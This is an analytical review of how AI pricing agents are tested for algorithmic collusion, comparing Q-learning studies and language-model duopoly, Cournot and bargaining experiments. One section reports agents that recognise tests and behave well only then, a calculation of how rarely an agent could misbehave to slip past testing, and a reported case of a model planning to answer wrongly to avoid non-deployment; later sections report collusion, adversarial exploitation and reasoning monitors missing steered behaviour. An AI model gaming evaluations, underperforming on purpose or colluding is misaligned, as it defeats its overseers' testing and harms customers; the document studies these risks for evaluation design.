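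Of 1,000 simulated markets, about 41 per cent ended in win-stay lose-shift, 2 per cent in grim trigger and 4 per cent in constant low prices. The remaining 53 per cent did not reach an equilibrium, so at least one firm's strategy was not a best response to the other's. Both firms nevertheless charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. Some of the programs had learned what can fairly be called collusion, but a substantial share of the high prices came from pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium.

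Calvano and co-authors had tested for punishment by forcing one firm to cut its price and watching what followed. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that passes this test without being collusive:

| Period | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | High | High |
| Forced cut by firm 1 | Low | High |
| Next period | Low | Low |
| After that | High | High |

When firm 1 cuts its price, it earns 36.8 and then 22.3, for a total of 59.1, compared with 67.5 for two periods at the high price. Firm 2 therefore appears to have punished the cut. But firm 1's strategy keeps its price high after a cut by firm 2, so firm 2 could undercut it in every period and earn 36.8 each time instead of 33.75. Firm 2 has failed to learn this, so its restraint is no evidence that it prefers cooperation.

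Even random choices can look cooperative. In the original experiment, the programs chose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Random choice among these gives an average price of 1.70, halfway between the Nash and joint-profit prices, and an average profit of 28.0, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price. If the range of prices had been centred on the Nash price, random pricing would have earned an average of only 17.2. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the programs priced almost entirely at random for the first 165 periods. At the experiment's discount rate, those periods account for at least 99.9 per cent of a firm's discounted profit.

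High prices can persist because the pricing programs stop experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock in a fixed set of prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that these prices are above the competitive level. Some of the policies that lead to high prices involve punishment, and others are what the paper calls naive collusion. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to the firms, and leaves open whether other algorithms could reach them faster.

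A solo test wouldn't necessarily catch such mistakes. The bandit algorithm that Hansen and colleagues studied found the best prices for a single firm, but two competing copies could settle at high prices. Such programs could pass a competency test and produce similar prices run after run without either aiming to cooperate.

One way to test for mistaken learning is to give the agent the information it failed to learn. If firm 2 in the example is told firm 1's strategy and then begins to undercut firm 1, its earlier restraint must have come from ignorance. Mistaken learning is less of a problem in the pay test, because no other learner is involved and the agent sees each worker's pay and revenue after every period, so it can work out the workers' productivities from a few records.

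### The evaluator as a player

Even when a task involves no other decision-maker, an evaluator may use the test results to decide whether to use the model. An agent that takes this into account faces a strategic problem. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) analyse testing as a game between the evaluator and the agent in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They stress that the agent needn't have desires or consciousness for the problem to arise. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

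In their example, a company tests an agent 1,000 times and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if it never misbehaves in a test. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent would prefer to misbehave once deployed. If such an agent misbehaved on a random 1 per cent of all tasks, it would almost certainly fail, so a clean record would reduce the probability from 50 per cent to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the agent can recognise a test, it will behave well in all 1,000, and the probability will stay at 50 per cent.

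An agent that cannot tell tests from real tasks could still act strategically by misbehaving rarely. Suppose that it misbehaves on each task with probability $p$ and wants to do so as often as possible after deployment. The expected number of times is

$$10{,}000\,p\,(1-p)^{1000}$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 1 in 1,000. The agent would then pass the tests 37 per cent of the time, and a clean record would lower the company's estimate from 50 to 27 per cent. Hiding the difference between tests and real tasks makes the tests informative again, but far less so than the calculation with a fixed 1 per cent rate suggests.

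An agent can deliberately do badly on a competency test, but it cannot easily find the best price or assignment unless it has the ability, so a pass is fairly robust evidence of ability. A litmus test has no wrong answers, so an agent can choose whichever trade-off it expects the evaluator to approve of. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then suspected that the real test was of its ethics, and answered correctly. Its answers show what it knew, but they are poor evidence of what it would have done without that suspicion.

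Repeating the test wouldn't solve this, because an agent that consistently tailors its choices to the evaluator would get a high reliability score. The evaluator would instead have to vary what the agent has reason to believe about who will see its choices and what depends on them, and check whether the litmus score changes.

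## Whether success alone predicts behaviour against rivals

An agent that can find the best price alone may compete hard or keep prices high once it has a competitor. Fish and colleagues tested the same seven models in both the solo test and the pricing duopoly in *EconEvals*, so the results can be compared directly.

### Seven models in both settings

In the duopoly, two copies of a model set prices for 300 periods. The litmus score depends on their average price over the last 50 periods. It is 0 at or below the Nash price of 1.47, 1 at or above the joint-profit price of 1.92, and rises linearly in between. Fish and colleagues ran each model 21 times, except GPT-4.1, which they ran 12 times. The second column converts the litmus scores back into prices.

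| Model | Equivalent price | Litmus score | Reliability score | Solo runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.79 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.68 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.66 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.60 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.54 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.49 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 3 of 3 |

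The five models that passed every solo run have litmus scores from 0.04 to 0.71. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error is about 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost identically in the duopoly, although one passed every solo run and the other failed every one.

Passing the solo test is therefore a poor predictor of how a model prices against a copy of itself, partly because the competency score is coarse. It can take only four values, and five of the seven models have the highest one.

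On a finer measure of solo skill, however, the better models tended to collude less. Six of these models also have scores on the one-product pricing benchmark, where customers' price sensitivity drifts. Their order on that benchmark, from best to worst, matches their order from least to most collusive, except that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is −0.94, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 1.7 per cent of the time. The correlation weakens to −0.77 with four products and −0.71 with ten.

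Models that are good at finding profitable prices may learn that undercutting is profitable and so drive each other towards the Nash price, while weaker models may leave prices high because they search badly. If so, the litmus score partly measures poor optimisation, even among models that passed the solo test. But the sample is only six models, and the better ones are mostly newer, so some other change between generations could explain the pattern.

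Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern despite its solo failures. Because it failed the competency test, an evaluator shouldn't read its litmus score of 0.29 as a choice. Its high reliability score doesn't change that, because a consistent habit of searching would also produce consistent scores. Suppose both agents charge the Nash price in 40 of the last 50 periods and test prices around 2.13 in the other ten. Their average price would be 1.60 and their litmus score 0.29, even though they competed fully in most periods. An agent with this habit would also tend to fail the solo test.

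### GPT-5 and GPT-5.2

GPT-5 priced close to the Nash level, but its successor GPT-5.2 did not. In the February 2026 replication by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, which give litmus scores of about 0.70 and 0.55. The average is above the median, so a few markets probably had very high prices. The median profit was 29.2, compared with about 31 for two firms that both keep their price at 1.72.

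The two experiments differed in at least four ways. The model was newer than GPT-5 and ran at high reasoning effort rather than GPT-5's default medium setting. The software around it was also different, and its instructions told it not to take actions that undermine profitability, while GPT-5's put more weight on exploring.

More reasoning could have raised or lowered the price. A model that thinks for longer might work out that undercutting is profitable, or that a price war would cost more than undercutting earns. An evaluator could find out which difference mattered by running both models at both effort levels with the same software and instructions.

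### What two agents would score if they ignored each other

A high litmus score doesn't require coordination. By calculation, two agents that ignored each other and both charged the solo price of 1.80 would score about 0.73, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.71. GPT-4o also passed all its solo runs, so it may have priced as if it were alone, but these results don't establish that it did.

The spread of GPT-4o's results counts against that explanation. If every run had ended within 5 per cent of the solo price, as the solo test requires, all the scores would lie between 0.53 and 0.93, and their standard deviation could hardly exceed 0.20. GPT-4o's was 0.27, so some of its scores must have been well outside that range.

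It is also unclear how the agents would arrive at 1.80. They start the duopoly without having played the solo market, so they have no solo price to carry over. An agent that experimented while its competitor stayed at 1.80 would find that a price of 1.61 earns 36.4, compared with 32.7 at 1.80. Both agents could still settle near 1.80 if their experiments happened to move together. By the earlier reasoning about sellers that ignore their competitors, this would happen if one firm's price tended to be about 0.69 higher whenever the other's was one unit higher.

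There is some evidence that GPT-4 agents responded to each other, because an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer measured this over periods 101 to 300, allowing each firm in each run its own average price. The estimate is more than twice its standard error with the profit opening, but it is much smaller with the undercutting opening and gives only weak evidence of any response there.

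This is only a correlation. Two agents whose prices happened to rise and fall together could produce it without reacting to each other. The rewinding experiments don't settle this either, because the researchers changed the agent's written plans but not the competitor's price.

A more direct test is to rewind a run, change the competitor's price, and see what the agent does next. Suppose the competitor has been charging 1.80, cuts its price to 1.60 for one period, and then returns to 1.80. Here is what agents with four simple rules would charge:

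| The agent's rule | Before the cut | One period after the cut | Two periods after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge the solo price | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Copy the competitor's last price | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Best-respond to the competitor's last price | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| Punish a cut with three periods at the Nash price | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Raising the competitor's price to 3.00 also helps distinguish a copier, which would charge 3.00 too, from an agent that best-responds, which would charge only 1.80. Because a language model's answers vary, the evaluator would have to run each version many times and compare the results with repeated runs in which the competitor's price stayed the same.

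This test can separate agents that ignore their competitor from agents that respond to it. But a response that looks like punishment doesn't prove collusion, as den Boer and colleagues showed with a counterexample.

### From a frozen rival to another language model

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested language models against three kinds of rival in turn: one that never changes its behaviour, one that best-responds, and another language model. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the price depends on total output. In this version, each firm also chooses how much to invest in lowering its costs.

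With two firms, the price is 300 divided by total output. A firm that produces $q_i$ units and invests $b_i$, up to a limit of 15, earns

$$\pi_i=\left(\frac{300}{q_1+q_2}-w_i\right)q_i-b_i,\qquad w_i=1-0.5\sqrt{\frac{b_i}{15}}$$

so its cost per unit, $w_i$, falls from 1 to 0.5 as its investment rises to the limit. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 150 units, invests 15 and earns 60, and the price is 1.

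A solo test would be impossible in this market. A lone firm's revenue would be 300 however much it produced, so it could always increase its profit by producing less, and there would be no best output level. The simplest usable test has a frozen rival.

Deshpande and Jacobson began with a rival that always produced 150 units and invested 15. They ran three models three times each, for up to 150 periods. GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 periods on average. GPT-4o settled on it in two runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one.

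The next rival chose its best response to the previous period's output. GPT-4 again ended close to the equilibrium in all three runs, with average prices of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. GPT-4o's output and price converged in two of its three runs.

Then GPT-4 played against itself in nine markets of 300 periods each. Both agents kept investment fairly close to the limit but cut output, in some cases to half the equilibrium level. Average prices ranged from about 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent above equilibrium, and at times the price was more than double the equilibrium level. Profits were usually above 60, though the two firms often shared them unevenly.

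Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents restrained their output deliberately, since GPT-4 had shown that it could optimise against the other rivals. But those two tests were less demanding than they look, because an agent could have passed both by repeating the choices given in the prompt. According to the prompt, the agent had produced about 150 units last time and had invested the maximum. GPT-4 did try other strategies before settling on one, but the prompt gave it a very good starting point.

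The best-responding rival also barely reacted to the agent's output. Its best response to an output of $q$ is $\sqrt{600q}-q$, so it produces 148 units if the agent produces 120, and 149 if the agent produces 180. The agent's best constant output is 150, the same as against the frozen rival. GPT-4 could therefore pass both Cournot tests without considering how the other firm would react. In the pricing duopoly, by contrast, the best constant price is higher against a best-responding competitor than against one frozen at the Nash price.

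Against another language model, the other firm's reaction matters a great deal. The profits below assume that both firms invest the maximum.

| Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce 150 | 1.00 | 60 each |
| One produces 75, the other 150 | 1.33 | 47.5 and 110 |
| Both produce 75 | 2.00 | 97.5 each |

A firm that halves its output alone loses money, but both firms gain if both do it. The first two rivals could never reward such a cut by matching it, so success against them couldn't show whether GPT-4 would try it. A second GPT-4 agent also changes its output while it experiments, so each agent may mistake the effect of the other's change for the effect of its own. This problem hardly arises with a rival that stays near 150. Either this confusion or mutual restraint could lead to low output and high prices.

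Deshpande and Jacobson give two further reasons for thinking that the agents acted deliberately. The first is that the agents' investment stayed close to the best level. But maximum investment is best for any firm that produces more than 60 units, so an agent can invest well without having found the best output. The second is a simulation in which best-responding programs replaced the agents and returned to the equilibrium in about three rounds from every position the agents had reached. This shows that a program with the profit formula could reach the equilibrium quickly, but not that GPT-4 could have found its best response from the data it had.

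A frozen rival that produces only 75 units would be a better check. The best response against it is to produce 137, which earns 110. If GPT-4 found this output against the frozen rival but stayed near 75 against another GPT-4 agent, restraint would be a much more convincing explanation.

A market with five firms of different sizes gives somewhat better evidence that GPT-4 can optimise among rivals. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium output and the smallest produced more, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the equilibrium. The smallest firm should produce more in this situation, because if the others cut their combined output from 950 units to 780, its best output rises from 50 to about 126. The same logic would lead the mid-sized firms to produce more, but they produced less. They may have been holding back to keep the price up, or missed a chance to earn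 more.

When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with best-responding programs, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level. The model and its instructions did not change, so its behaviour depended heavily on its rivals.

### Similar skill, different cooperation

A comparison of many more models supports the same conclusion. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games against each other and against scripted opponents. The models' coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of only 6 per cent of the average. Their scores for strategic depth, which reflect how many steps a model takes in reasoning about others, varied by 11 per cent.

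Cooperation varied much more. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. A model's developer was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

All of these games involve other players, so the results don't compare solo skill with behaviour against rivals. But they show that models with similar strategic skill can behave very differently when several choices are defensible.

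The final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma comes closest to a solo decision. Nobody can respond afterwards, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In the ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

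Gemini 3 Pro evidently took account of the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have applied the same reasoning. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out the second explanation. Asking the model which final move earns the most would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that answers correctly and then cooperates hasn't misunderstood the payoffs.

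Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A firm that upgrades its pricing agent to a newer model with a better solo score could therefore see very different behaviour towards competitors.

### Adding competitors to a simulated business

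Vending-Bench and its multi-agent version, Arena, offer a similar comparison in a more lifelike setting. The drop in a model's income between the two does not by itself measure how well the model copes with rivals, because the businesses in Arena share customers and even a perfect agent should earn less there.

In the pricing market, the size of the fall in earnings can be misleading. A firm in the duopoly earns 60 per cent less than the best a lone seller can do if both firms charge the Nash price, but only 39 per cent less if both charge the joint-profit price. The agents with the smaller fall may therefore have kept prices high together rather than competed better. An evaluator would also have to look at prices and the rivals' incomes.

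Agents that share a market can also collude, which an agent tested alone has no competitor to do with. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note that in 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, reported an experiment in which language models could communicate by means other than prices and used this to collude. A high score in a solo test is therefore no evidence that an agent would refuse to collude.

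### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An evaluator can build an opponent that looks for ways to profit from a model, instead of observing how the model behaves against copies of itself. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, do this with a fixed target model and an opponent based on GPT-5.2. A program writes many variants of the opponent's instructions, plays each one against the target, keeps those that earn the most, and repeats. The program receives no list of known attacks and uses no judge to label the opponent's behaviour.

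In one of the four games, two players bargain over 100 points. Each has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 points to share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Before the search, the opponent earned an average of 20.5 points against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which is close to an even split. After the search, it earned 65. GPT-OSS-120B was accepting deals in which it lost 25 points, when it could have refused and ended with zero. The opponent's average also rose against GPT-5.2 itself, from 20.25 to 39.10.

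The successful opponents mostly used urgency, made-up constraints and false claims about the rules. A solo test of bargaining arithmetic would probably miss the target's weakness to these tactics, because the target may struggle to decide which statements to believe. To check, an evaluator could show the target the same final offer without any messages. If the target then refused, the messages must have caused the mistake.

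Wang and colleagues also had each target summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. GPT-OSS-120B's average result against the same opponent rose from −25 to 7. A real competitor could search again for an approach that still works, but Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the protected models held up against new searches in most settings, though some needed further rounds of training.

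This method is well suited to finding losses, but a profit-seeking opponent may also discover that cooperation is profitable. For example, an opponent facing a pricing agent that copies its competitor's last price would do best to hold the price that maximises their joint profit. Neither firm would exploit the other, but customers would pay as much as under a monopoly. An evaluator who looked only for the target's losses would give the pricing agent a good mark.

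In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) separately measure how well a strategy does with the partner it trained with, and how well it and its opponent do when the opponent plays the best response to it. In their prisoner's dilemma example, tit-for-tat and a strategy that always cooperates cooperate perfectly as partners. Against a best-responding opponent, tit-for-tat keeps its score of about 60, because the best response to it is to cooperate, while the strategy that always cooperates drops to about 12.

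They found the same contrast among pricing algorithms. Strategies learned by UCB, the bandit algorithm, colluded with their training partners but could often be exploited, whereas some Q-learning strategies kept colluding even with an opponent that best-responded. These Q-learning strategies are more worrying for a regulator because a competitor has no incentive to undercut the high prices.

### Certification before use

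*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that models should have to pass a test of their behaviour before they make market decisions, partly because two other safeguards failed in its pricing experiments. One was instructing the agents not to collude, which made little difference or even raised prices.

The second was to read the agents' reasoning. The researchers added a pattern, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity, and could raise or lower prices and profits by varying its strength. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that seven language models acting as judges could not detect the change from the written reasoning. The correlation between their judgements and the agents' behaviour was 0.025, practically zero.

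The solo test couldn't serve as the certificate, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 both passed it and then priced at opposite ends of the scale against rivals. A certificate would have to rest on tests with rivals, which take many more runs. If a regulator wanted to cover ten models with two sets of instructions each, there would be 20 agents and 210 possible pairings, including each agent with its own copy. At 21 runs per pairing, the tests would take about 2.6 million pricing decisions, compared with 18,000 for three solo runs of every agent.

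Even then, the certificate would cover only the model versions, instructions and software tested. The differences between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and between successive models in Affonso's study, suggest that each new version would need its own test. An agent that recognised the test could also compete during it and behave differently afterwards. The position paper acknowledges that adequate certification will be difficult to design.

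One advantage of certification over interpreting an agent's motives is that a regulator concerned with what customers pay doesn't have to decide whether a price of 1.79 came from coordination, copying or poor search. It can set a limit on prices in the test markets and reject any agent that exceeds it. The cause matters when the developer tries to fix the agent, because better search might lower prices that come from poor optimisation but would do little about deliberate restraint.
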